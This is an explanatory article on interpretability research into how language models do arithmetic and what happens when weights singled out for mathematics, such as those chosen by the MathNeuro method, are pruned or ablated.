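# Math-specific parameters in language models and their fragility

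## What are math-specific parameters, and what would make them fragile?

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (*Math Neurosurgery*, 2024) removed nearly all of a small language model's ability to solve grade-school math problems by setting fewer than 2% of its weights to zero. The model's scores on reading comprehension and general knowledge fell only about as far as they did when the researchers set the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero.

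A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), adds it, and predicts again. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions, and even a small model has a billion of them. Christ and colleagues scored each weight twice, once on math problems and once on other text, by multiplying the size of the weight by the strength of the signal that reaches it. They took the weights that ranked near the top on math and excluded those that also ranked near the top on the other text. They called the remaining weights math-specific parameters, but this selection doesn't establish what the weights do, or that they do it only for math.

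### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers built to one plan. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that turns up in many of the studies, has 32 layers and about eight billion weights. For every token in the text, the model keeps a running list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B) called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds something to it, in two steps:

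stream ← stream + attention(stream)
stream ← stream + MLP(stream)

Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head weights the earlier tokens by relevance and copies information from them into the current token's stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens heads to routers. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works only on what is already in the current token's stream. To finish "7 + 5 =", a model must therefore use attention to bring the 7 and the 5 into the last token's stream before an MLP there can combine them.

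In the Llama family the MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

Two tables of weights, W_gate and W_up, each turn the 4,096 numbers of the stream into 14,336 intermediate ones. The model applies a simple nonlinear function σ to the numbers from W_gate, multiplies the two sets entry by entry (⊙), and uses W_down to turn the result back into 4,096 numbers. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) and most of this literature use "neuron" to mean one of those 14,336 intermediate values together with the weights leading in and out of it. A neuron's activation is its value on a particular input.

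*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that components only add to the stream, so the stream's content at any depth is the original token plus everything earlier components have added. Deleting a component removes its contribution and leaves the rest in place, so a model with missing pieces still runs, often well enough to be tested.

### What a study can remove

Pruning permanently deletes part of a model, while ablation temporarily sets it to zero or its average value during a run to see what depended on it. Studies apply these methods to parts of very different sizes, and results at one size don't automatically hold at another.

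A weight is a single connection. Christ and colleagues pruned individual weights, so they could thin out a layer without removing any whole part of it. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 weights in each of the three tables, or 12,288 in all. Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons in that model's layer 18, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). Those neurons hold about 344,000 weights, or about 0.004% of the model.

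Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 218 million weights, or 2.7% of the total, including every kind of attention and MLP weight. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models, which removes weights regardless of what each one does.

A direction in weight space is harder to picture, because it is a way of changing the weights together rather than a part of the model. In a toy model with two weights, a and b, whose output depends only on a − b, raising both by the same amount changes nothing, while raising a and lowering b changes the output quickly. Ranking the weights individually would miss this, because the effect depends on how they move together. Real models have billions of weights and correspondingly more directions. Researchers can remove the part of the weights that lies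 along some of these directions, which alters the connections slightly but leaves them all in place.

### The four tests

Most of the evidence comes from two mathematics tests and two language tests. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one of them, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 harder problems from high-school competitions. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to see that there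 are two cases. One pair is both yellow and six pairs have two different colors, for a total of 7.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduces MMLU, which tests general and professional knowledge in 57 subjects. One anatomy question asks for the embryological origin of the hyoid bone and offers four combinations of pharyngeal arches (the answer is the second and third). *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) tests reading comprehension with passages from English exams for Chinese school students. In one passage, Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she can't afford the postage. She later explains that she had already learned the news from marks on the envelope. The question asks why she returned the letter, and the correct answer is that she already knew what it said, though a careless reader would pick "no money".

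Both language tests contain some mathematics. MMLU includes elementary, high-school and college mathematics, and a few RACE questions need simple arithmetic, such as working out how many hours a park is open between 8 am and 5 pm. When these tests serve as the "other text" in the selection of weights, a weight used for arithmetic may rank as generally useful and be left off the list of math-specific weights. Christ and colleagues kept all of MMLU. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the procedure in four languages, excluded the strongly quantitative subjects for this reason.

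The bigger difference between the two pairs of tests is how a model answers. On GSM8K and MATH, it writes a chain of thought, meaning the intermediate steps of a solution, and then a final answer. Only the final answer is scored, and it must match the reference exactly. Writing the steps still helps the model answer correctly. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. On MMLU and RACE, the model writes nothing, and the testing software counts whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

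Exact-match scoring also depends on how the scorer finds the answer in the text. For GSM8K, a strict rule accepts only an answer in the prescribed closing phrase, while a flexible rule searches for anything that looks like a number. Shomali and colleagues scored the same unpruned model, Qwen3 4B, at 73.5% under the strict rule and 81.5% under the flexible one. On German translations it scored 68.5% strict and 40.0% flexible, so the flexible rule doesn't always give the higher score. In one case, pruning about 16,000 weights raised the English score by 19.3% under the strict rule and by 4.7% under the flexible one, largely because the pruned model followed the requested format more closely.

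MATH answers can be fractions or formulas, which makes matching even harder. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports differences of up to five points between evaluation programs. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* lists three scorers for the hardest questions: one compares text, one checks algebraic equality, and one uses another language model as a judge. A math score can therefore change after pruning because of the model's mathematics, its writing, or the format of its last line.

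### Two meanings of "fragile"

The pruning result shows that mathematics is fragile under targeted damage, because deleting weights chosen for their importance to mathematics removes the ability. A separate claim is that mathematics is also fragile under untargeted damage, meaning that changes not aimed at any particular ability hurt it most. The layer-pruning study by Shrestha and colleagues is an example of untargeted damage. They removed layers either from the end of the model or according to how little each one altered the residual stream on a sample of text, then retrained the models to recover performance. Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but 63.4% on tests with written answers, which included GSM8K, coding and summarization.

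The targeted result does not by itself explain the untargeted one. Suppose that 2% of a model's weights serve only arithmetic and another 2% serve only French. Deleting the arithmetic weights would remove the model's arithmetic, and deleting the French weights would likewise remove its French. Deleting a tenth of all the weights at random would remove about a tenth of each group, and nothing in this example implies that arithmetic would be damaged more than French.

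Evidence from real weights fits this picture fairly well. Christ and colleagues found that the math-specific parameters of Llama 3.2 1B are spread roughly evenly across its 16 layers, so removing one layer removes about a sixteenth of them and about a sixteenth of the other parameters in the stack. When Shomali and colleagues pruned random portions of their math-specific sets, the math score fell roughly in proportion to the amount removed. Their results showed no sign of a few critical weights that the rest depend on. If the same holds for changes other than pruning, damaging a few percent of the set should by itself do modest harm.

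Inferring untargeted fragility from targeted fragility requires an additional fact. The change might disturb math-specific weights more than others, or the model might be able to lose fewer of the weights it uses for math than of those it uses for reading. Either explanation would have to be tested by measurement.

A large drop in math scores under layer pruning also doesn't show that a model has math-specific weights. Math scores could fall the most in a model without any such weights, because math tests require long written answers in which one mistake spoils the result. Coding tests also require such answers, and Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain single layers sharply lowered coding scores. The claim that architecture changes harm math by disturbing math-specific weights links the two kinds of fragility. It is a hypothesis, and demonstrating each kind separately would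 not confirm it.

### Measuring a loss

Comparing how much different abilities declined requires a common scale. Most studies use retention, the score after a change divided by the score before it. If a change lowers a model's score from 80% to 40% on GSM8K and from 68% to 60% on MMLU, retention is 50% on GSM8K and 88% on MMLU.

This flatters MMLU. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on four-option questions, whereas blind guessing gets almost nothing on GSM8K, where the answer could be any whole number. If the change had wrecked the model completely, it would still show 25/68, or 37%, retention on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K. A reader might take that for selective damage to mathematics when in fact nothing had survived. The remedy is to count only the part of the score above chance:

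chance-corrected retention = (after − chance) / (before − chance)

For MMLU in the example, this gives (60 − 25) / (68 − 25), or 81%. GSM8K stays at 50%, so the gap between the two narrows from 38 points to 31.

The correction matters most for small models, which start closer to chance. The table compares the invented example with two cases calculated from Shomali and colleagues' English results for Llama 3.2 1B. They chose the math-specific weights from the top-ranked weights in each layer, and the percentage in the label is the share that counted as top-ranked.

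| Case | Before | After | Retention | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: GSM8K | 80 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| Invented: MMLU | 68 | 60 | 88% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, top 1%: MMLU | 45.8 | 40.2 | 88% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, top 5%: RACE | 37.9 | 30.3 | 80% | 41% |

The drop on RACE looks like a fifth, but it is more than half of what the model could do beyond guessing, so "reading comprehension survived" would be a poor description of the last row. Math performance still fell far more, with GSM8K retention of about 7% in the same two experiments.

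The layer-pruning figures should also be corrected for chance. Two of the seven multiple-choice tests behind the figure of nearly 90%, PIQA and WinoGrande, have only two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%. If a model's score on such a test falls from 80% to 72%, it retains 90% of its performance before the correction and 73% after it.

Even a corrected figure can't be more precise than the scores used to calculate it. Christ et al. and Shomali et al. both tested models on only 200 GSM8K problems to save computing time. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. A drop from 34% to 2% is far larger than that, but a difference of a few points between two pruning methods may be noise.

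## How do language models do arithmetic, and which components do it?

A Llama 3 model completes "36 + 59 =" in a single step because its vocabulary has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999. It can't write the 5 first and then carry the 1, so one pass through the layers has to give the token "95" a higher score than every other token. Google's Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits and predicts only the next digit at each step. Most of the detailed research uses Llama models and short sums like this one, so it covers the arithmetic inside a math problem but little of the rest of the solution.

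### Moving the numbers to the last token

The model predicts the answer at the last token, here the equals sign, so attention first has to bring the operands, 36 and 59, to it. Stolfo and colleagues (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, studied arithmetic with causal mediation. The method runs a model on one sum, swaps in a single component's output from a different sum, and measures how far the prediction shifts toward the other sum's answer. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, follow that work in scoring the shift as

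effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where r is the right answer to the original sum, r′ is the right answer to the other one, and P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. If a swap lowers the probability of 95 from 80% to 40% and raises that of the other answer from 10% to 30%, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1), or 1.5. Swapping a component that plays no part in the sum gives an effect near zero.

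In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) made swaps of this kind layer by layer in Llama 3 8B, using pairs of sums that differed in only one operand. Attention carried information about the second operand to the last token in layer 15, and information about the first in layer 16. (These studies number the 32 layers from 0 to 31.) In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) traced the transfer to individual heads, using 99 sums of three numbers that the same model answers correctly. One head in layer 16 put 98% of its attention on the first number. Setting that head's output at the last token to zero reduced accuracy from 100% to 19%.

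To find the layer at which the answer appears, Naganna and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict it from the last token's residual stream at each layer. In Llama 3 8B, the probe first got more than half of the answers right at layer 19, whether the problem was written in symbols, Python code or words.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

*Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. On one, the model adds "about 36" and "about 60" to get a sum near 92. On the other, it combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5, as if from a memorized addition table. The model needs both paths to get 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

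The researchers traced these paths in a replacement model, where more interpretable components stand in for the MLPs and imitate their output, so the paths could partly reflect the replacement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) eases this concern somewhat, at least for Llama. It reports the same types of signal in the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, tested on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In layer 21, one neuron tracks the last digit of the sum and another tracks whether the sum is odd or even.

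### Heuristics, circles and digits

Researchers disagree about how to describe what the MLPs do with the operands. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes a "bag of heuristics" in which each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the operands or the result, and many such neurons together produce the answer. A neuron might respond to sums between 200 and 290, or to sums that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. On this view, the model has no single procedure for addition.

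Naganna and colleagues applied this classification to the neurons in Llama 3 8B that mattered for addition in all three formats (symbols, code and words). On plain sums, 808 neurons responded to digit patterns in the result, 596 to its remainder after division by some number, and 387 to the range it fell in. Only 222 responded to digit patterns in an operand. A neuron can have several labels, and these often changed between formats. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons received exactly the same set of labels in all three, and for the other three operations the share was between 20% and 25%.

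Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose something closer to a real algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number n partly as a position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the position is

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

so the point goes once around for every T numbers. Adding a direction that grows steadily with n stretches the circle into a helix. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. Here is what the circles give for 36 + 59:

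| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95, 195, 295, ... |

In principle, the circle with period 100 is enough to identify any sum below 100. But 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could turn one into the other. On the circle with period 2, they are on opposite sides.

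Adding angles requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. The MLPs in Llama models multiply two sets of intermediate numbers together, so they could produce such terms.

Baeumel and colleagues explain arithmetic in terms of decimal digits. They ran Llama 3 8B on 1,000 three-digit additions with no carrying, and scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguished the sums at one digit position. For example, a neuron with similar activations on 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 may be computing the 7 + 1 in the ones place. They then tested the group of neurons for each digit position by replacing its activations with those from another problem. If the original problem is 347 + 231 = 578 and the new activations come from 261 + 512 = 773, replacing only the ones group should change the answer to 573.

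The model's top answer changed to the intended number in 51% of the 200 pairs for the ones digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The groups affect separate digits, but the separation isn't very clean. When the researchers swapped the ones group in the 8B model, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability on average. The intended answer gained 31 points, and other mixtures of the two answers' digits gained 18. The remaining 30 points went to outputs that weren't mixtures of the two answers.

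Some of the disagreement is about what to call the same neurons. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in the ones group that responds to even sums, and one in the hundreds group that responds to sums from 900 to 999. Both would count as heuristics in Nikankin's scheme. The even-sum neuron would also fit on the circle with period 2, so finding such a neuron doesn't distinguish between the accounts.

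The accounts differ on carrying. If a model adds 36 + 59 digit by digit, it gets 5 from 6 + 9 and 8 from 3 + 5, and something else must turn the 8 into a 9. The circle with period 100 never separates the digits, so the carry needs no extra step. Baeumel and colleagues tested this by taking the group of neurons for the ones digit from a problem that carries, 347 + 415 = 762, and swapping it into a problem whose answer was 578. Over 200 such pairs, the model preferred answers like 572, with no carry, to answers like 582. They concluded that other components probably handle carries. Simply combining a rough sum with a last digit would have favored 582, which is closer to 578. However, the researchers chose the neurons using only sums without carries, so they may have left out neurons that handle both the ones digit and its carry.

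The accounts also differ widely in how many neurons they identify. In each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B, more than 8,000 MLP neurons, about 60% of the total, belong to one of Baeumel's digit groups. The group mentioned in the previous section has only 28 neurons. Baeumel and colleagues selected every neuron whose activation varies with a digit, and many of those probably have little effect on the answer.

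### Keeping only a few neurons, or removing them

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found the 28 neurons by locating where the operands turn into a sum. They searched the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B for a small set of directions, at most 16 of the 4,096, that held a particular piece of information. They tested these directions by copying only that part of the stream from one prompt to another and checking whether the answer changed as planned. Copying could change the operands just before the MLP in layer 18, but this mostly stopped working just after it, where copying could change the result instead. They then picked the neurons in that MLP whose outgoing weights pointed most strongly along the directions for the result.

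The model uses the same neurons for more than plain addition. To work out which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall with the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each neuron's output changes the circle with the matching period. This is good evidence for the circle account in this model. However, the researchers could change the model's answer by editing the circles directly only when they made the edit ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests that other parts of the stream matter too.

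Researchers usually ask two things about a group like this. The group is necessary if removing it destroys the ability (a knockout test). It is sufficient if the ability survives when the group stays and its neighbors go (a keep-only test). A group can pass one test and fail the other. If two groups each do the whole job, both are sufficient and neither is necessary. Feucht and colleagues ran both tests by setting activations in layer 18 to zero:

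| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |

When the researchers kept only 28 neurons in the layer and switched off the other 99.8%, addition accuracy fell by only eight points. All of the attention layers and the MLPs in the other 31 layers were still working, so the 28 neurons weren't adding on their own. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, probably because the selection missed some neurons with long periods. Reversing the sign of the 28 activations reduced accuracy far more than removing them did, leaving it at 3%.

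#### Zero and mean ablation

The result of an ablation can depend on whether a researcher replaces an activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when the sum is even and 6 when it is odd. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which erases the information about parity but preserves the constant part that later layers receive on every prompt. Zero ablation removes the constant part too. The model may then fail because its residual stream is unlike any that occurred in training, even if the task didn't require information about parity.

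The two methods do almost the same thing to a neuron whose activation varies evenly around zero. Most of the 28 neurons seem to be roughly of this kind, but one that responds when both operands are even always has a negative activation, so zero is at the edge of its range. Some of the damage in the table could therefore come from the choice of zero.

#### Symbols, code and words

Naganna and colleagues used mean ablation to test whether the same neurons do the arithmetic when a problem is written in different formats. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and one-step word problems. For each format and operation, they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onward in Llama 3 8B by the effect of swapping them, then selected those that ranked near the top in all three formats.

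Their measure of success uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. They divide the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, so the result is 1 when the right answer comes out on top. Then they calculate

faithfulness = (kept − ablated) / (intact − ablated)

where "kept" is this ratio with only the chosen neurons left in the later MLPs, "ablated" is the ratio with every attention head and MLP neuron set to its mean, and "intact" is the ratio for the unmodified model.

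For addition and subtraction, the researchers kept roughly 100 to 500 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer and got faithfulness close to the intact model's. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect. The shared neurons are necessary and nearly sufficient for this part of the calculation, as long as attention and the first 16 layers stay intact.

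High faithfulness does not guarantee high accuracy, however. Suppose the ratio is 1 for the intact model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 0.95 with the chosen neurons kept. Faithfulness is then 90%, but a ratio of 0.95 means the model ranks another token above the right answer. If this happened on every problem, it would get them all wrong.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. When the failed run used the symbolic format, copying the shared neurons' activations into it from the successful run fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activations fixed almost none. The researchers conclude that the failures come from different activations in the same neurons, not from the use of different neurons. This seems plausible, but many of the copied neurons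 respond to the result itself, so copying their activations may simply insert the correct answer into the failed run. The experiment shows that these neurons control the output, but not what went wrong before the signal reached them.

#### A search that didn't start from arithmetic

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* found arithmetic neurons without searching for arithmetic specifically, unlike the studies so far. The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages of ordinary text, grouped the neurons that tended to matter on the same passages, and only then looked at what each group did. They found a group of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19, and a group of 42 for multiplication and division in layers 18 to 21. Both groups passed knockout and keep-only tests within their layers on a range of passages.

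In two examples, the model still predicts a number after a knockout, and the number is close to the correct one. One passage mentions 43 active cases and breaks off at "40 at the border and". The intact model continues with "three" at 88% probability, while the model without the eight neurons continues with "four" at 65%. Without the multiplication group, the model factors 799 as 17 × 43 instead of 17 × 47.

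The search did not start from a list of arithmetic tasks, so it provides useful independent support for a small addition mechanism around layer 18. The mechanism's exact size depends on the method. Sets of 8 and 28 neurons both passed their tests, but the tests used different prompts and standards for success.

### Signals that a model can do without

Researchers often guess what a component does by using the logit lens. This technique takes what the component adds to the stream and converts it directly into token scores, using the table that the model applies after its last layer. A high score for "95" suggests, but doesn't prove, that the component computes the sum or at least delivers it.

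Khan and colleagues show why this can be wrong. Their main subject was whether language-model agents can explain the parts of a known circuit, and to mark the agents' work they first ran their own experiments on ten components involved in three-number addition. Here is what they found for three of the MLPs:

| MLP in Llama 3 8B | Right answer among its top five tokens | Accuracy after zero ablation |
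|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 5% | 73.7% |
| Layer 29 | 39% | 100% |
| Layer 31 | 57% | 99.0% |

The model can do without the late MLPs that seem to carry the answer. In contrast, the MLP in layer 20 showed almost no sign of the answer, but removing it reduced performance by 26 points. Layer 31's output was also less specific than it looked, because it raised the scores of the operands and of sums of two of the three numbers almost as much as the score of the right answer. Two late attention heads also strongly favored the right answer under the logit lens, but they attended little to the operands, and removing them did not reduce performance.

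Three agents then tried to describe the same ten components. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and GPT-5.4 got six. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one, largely because it often treated a component's resemblance to the answer as proof of its function.

A component can matter even if the model works without it, since another may take over its work. Khan and colleagues found this with the heads that bring in the third number. Removing the main head lowered accuracy only to 75%. Removing a second head alone left accuracy at 98%, but removing it after the main head lowered accuracy from 75% to 41%, and removing a third lowered it to 12%. The researchers would have missed most of this if they had tested only one head at a time.

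Neurons in a group can also back each other up. The large-scale search found six neurons that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them changed almost nothing, but removing all six changed the predictions a lot. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron did severe damage. Neither group does arithmetic, so these results show only that redundancy varies a lot within one model.

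### What this implies for fragility

An exact answer depends on several partial signals all being right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right only 86% of the time. Feucht and colleagues found a small effect of this kind when they removed just the two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even. Some of the probability moved to neighboring answers with the wrong parity. The model's estimate of the answer's size was still good, but exact-match scoring counts a close answer as wrong.

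Errors in language often matter less than errors in arithmetic, even when the mechanism involved is just as small. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top word is "essential", but without the six neurons for "an" it is "crucial". The grammar is wrong, but the meaning survives, and a multiple-choice reading test would probably not detect the error. In arithmetic, changing "three" to "four" makes the answer wrong. The same disturbance could therefore reduce arithmetic performance more than language performance, even if it damaged both mechanisms equally.

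Redundancy works against this. A model with three heads that can fetch the same number may lose one with little harm, then fail quickly as it loses the others. Shomali and colleagues saw no such sudden failure when they pruned random portions of the math-specific weights. But those weights are spread over the whole model, so the total score could fall gradually even if many small mechanisms each failed suddenly at different stages of pruning.

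The kind of damage may matter as much as the amount. Feucht and colleagues' model kept 24% accuracy without the 28 neurons but only 3% when their signals were reversed, so a wrong signal can do more harm than a missing one. Replacing attention or lowering numerical precision leaves most components running but changes their inputs or outputs, so the effects could differ from those of pruning. None of these circuit studies tested such changes.

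Adding is only one part of solving a math problem. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) show that different components can handle different parts in a two-layer toy transformer. They trained it on sums in which either operand could be a letter whose value was given earlier in the text. Attention looked up the value, and the same MLP did the addition whether the operand was a number or a letter. On its own, the adding part got 99.94% of all the sums right. The model learned to add plain numbers first and to look up letters later. In a model like this, damage to the attention would spoil many answers but leave the adding intact.

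Larger models can also add correctly and still get the answer wrong. Llama 3.1 8B often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from layer 18 on failed month questions into a plain addition prompt, the model wrote the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month. Accuracy also depends heavily on wording. The model answered 81% of simple questions about adding up to twelve months correctly, but only 19% when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. In Naganna and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B got 97% of multiplications right in Python code, but 75% of the same multiplications in symbols and 65% in word problems.

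None of these tasks needs more than one calculation. A working addition circuit doesn't help a model spot the two cases in the marble problem from the MATH test. Christ and colleagues selected weights by their importance on whole math problems, so their set may include weights for reading the question, planning the steps and writing out the solution, as well as for doing the arithmetic.

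## What happens when the parameters singled out for mathematics are pruned?

MathNeuro, a method that Christ and colleagues released in 2024 and published at the language-processing conference ACL in 2025, runs a model on math problems and on other text. It records the size of the numbers that enter each table of weights, without checking the model's answers. It takes little compute because it doesn't need gradients, which are calculations of how a change in each weight would affect the model's error.

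### How MathNeuro scores a weight

The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking models that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. The usual approach had been to delete the smallest weights, which can remove the wrong ones when inputs differ greatly in size. Suppose a neuron computes y = 0.1·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, where x₁ is usually around 100 and x₂ around 1. The small weight contributes about 10 to the output and the large one only 0.5, so it is better to delete the large one. Inputs this uneven occur in models above about six billion weights, where a few of the numbers passed between layers are around 100 times larger than the rest.

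Wanda therefore multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight connecting input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all tokens in a sample. Deleting the weight changes output i by W_ij·x_j at each token, so the score measures the total size of that change. It doesn't measure whether later layers amplify or cancel the change.

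Sun and colleagues deleted the weights with the lowest scores, comparing only weights that feed the same output. Removing half of the weights in Llama 2 70B this way lowered its average accuracy on seven language tasks from 67.1% to 67.0%. Deleting the smallest weights instead lowered it to 60.9%. This is good evidence that weights with low scores matter little, at least for those tasks.

MathNeuro uses the other end of the ranking. It adds up each weight's score over a sample of math problems and takes the top K% of the weights in each layer. It does the same for a sample of other text, then removes from the math list every weight that is also on the other list:

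math-specific = top K% on math, minus top K% on other text

Longer passages raise all of the scores together, which doesn't affect a ranking.

#### A worked example

Take a table of weights with two outputs and three inputs:

W = [[0.5, 0.9, 0.6], [1.0, 0.4, 0.3]]

Suppose that the three inputs have norms of 4, 1 and 2 on math, and 2, 3 and 1 on other text. These are the scores:

| Weight | Input | Score on math | Score on other text |
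|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If we keep the top two weights on each list, the math list has 1.0 and 0.5, and the list for other text has 0.9 and 1.0. The weight of 1.0 has by far the highest score on math, but the method drops it because it is on both lists, which leaves only 0.5.

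Since |W| is the same in both scores, a weight's two scores can differ only because its input is more active on one kind of text. Both of the weights that read input 1 score twice as high on math as on other text. What separates them is their size. If an input has a norm of a on math and b on other text, MathNeuro selects the weights for which

t_math / a < |W| ≤ t_other / b

where t_math and t_other are the cutoffs for the two lists, and a weight gets onto a list only if its score is above the cutoff. In the example, a cutoff of 1.5 admits just the top two weights to each list. The range for input 1 then runs from 0.375 to 0.75, which includes 0.5 and excludes 1.0. The range for input 3 runs from 0.75 to 1.5, and both of its weights are too small. No weight on input 2 could ever qualify, because it would have to be larger than 1.5 and no larger than 0.5.

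MathNeuro selects medium-sized weights on inputs that are more active during math. The inputs to W_down are the activations of the MLP neurons, so each selected weight there leads out of a neuron that is more active on math problems. That neuron might be adding numbers, or it might respond to dollar signs or to the style of a word problem, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the weights are specific to mathematics.

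### Pruning five models

Christ and colleagues tested MathNeuro on Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B, and Llama models with one, three and eight billion weights. For each model, they drew 500 samples from GSM8K's training set and 500 from either RACE or MMLU, used these samples to select weights, and set those weights to zero. They then tested the pruned model on 200 GSM8K test problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt. They repeated this five times with new selection samples, and tried eight values of K between 0.01% and 15%.

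One of the three methods compared with MathNeuro prunes the top K% of weights for math without excluding those shared with other tasks (the reverse of Wanda, which prunes the lowest-scoring weights). This destroyed performance on math but also severely damaged performance on RACE and MMLU. In the largest model, some of this damage may come from pruning the weights that multiply the few very large inputs Sun and colleagues describe, since those weights would rank near the top on any text.

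LAPE, a method from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), had the opposite problem and failed to find weights that mattered for math. It was designed to find neurons that a model uses for only one or two languages. It measures how often each neuron's activation is above zero in each language and selects neurons whose activity is heavily concentrated in a few of them. Christ and colleagues replaced the languages with the datasets GSM8K, RACE and MMLU. One likely reason it failed is that LAPE ignores how strongly a neuron activates. If a neuron is above zero on half of the tokens in every dataset, LAPE does not identify it as math-specific, even if its activation is five times larger on math.

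The third comparison was random pruning of the same number of weights. In most cases, it reduced RACE and MMLU scores about as much as MathNeuro did. This comparison is the main evidence that the damage is selective, because it separates the effect of deleting these particular weights from the effect of deleting that many weights.

#### Choosing K

The main results use the value of K that worked best for each model, which was 15% for Llama 3.2 1B, 5% for Phi 1.5 and Gemma 2, between 1% and 2.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Picking the best of eight settings makes any method look somewhat better than it is. That choice alone can't explain an effect this large, but it might partly explain why the side effects are small.

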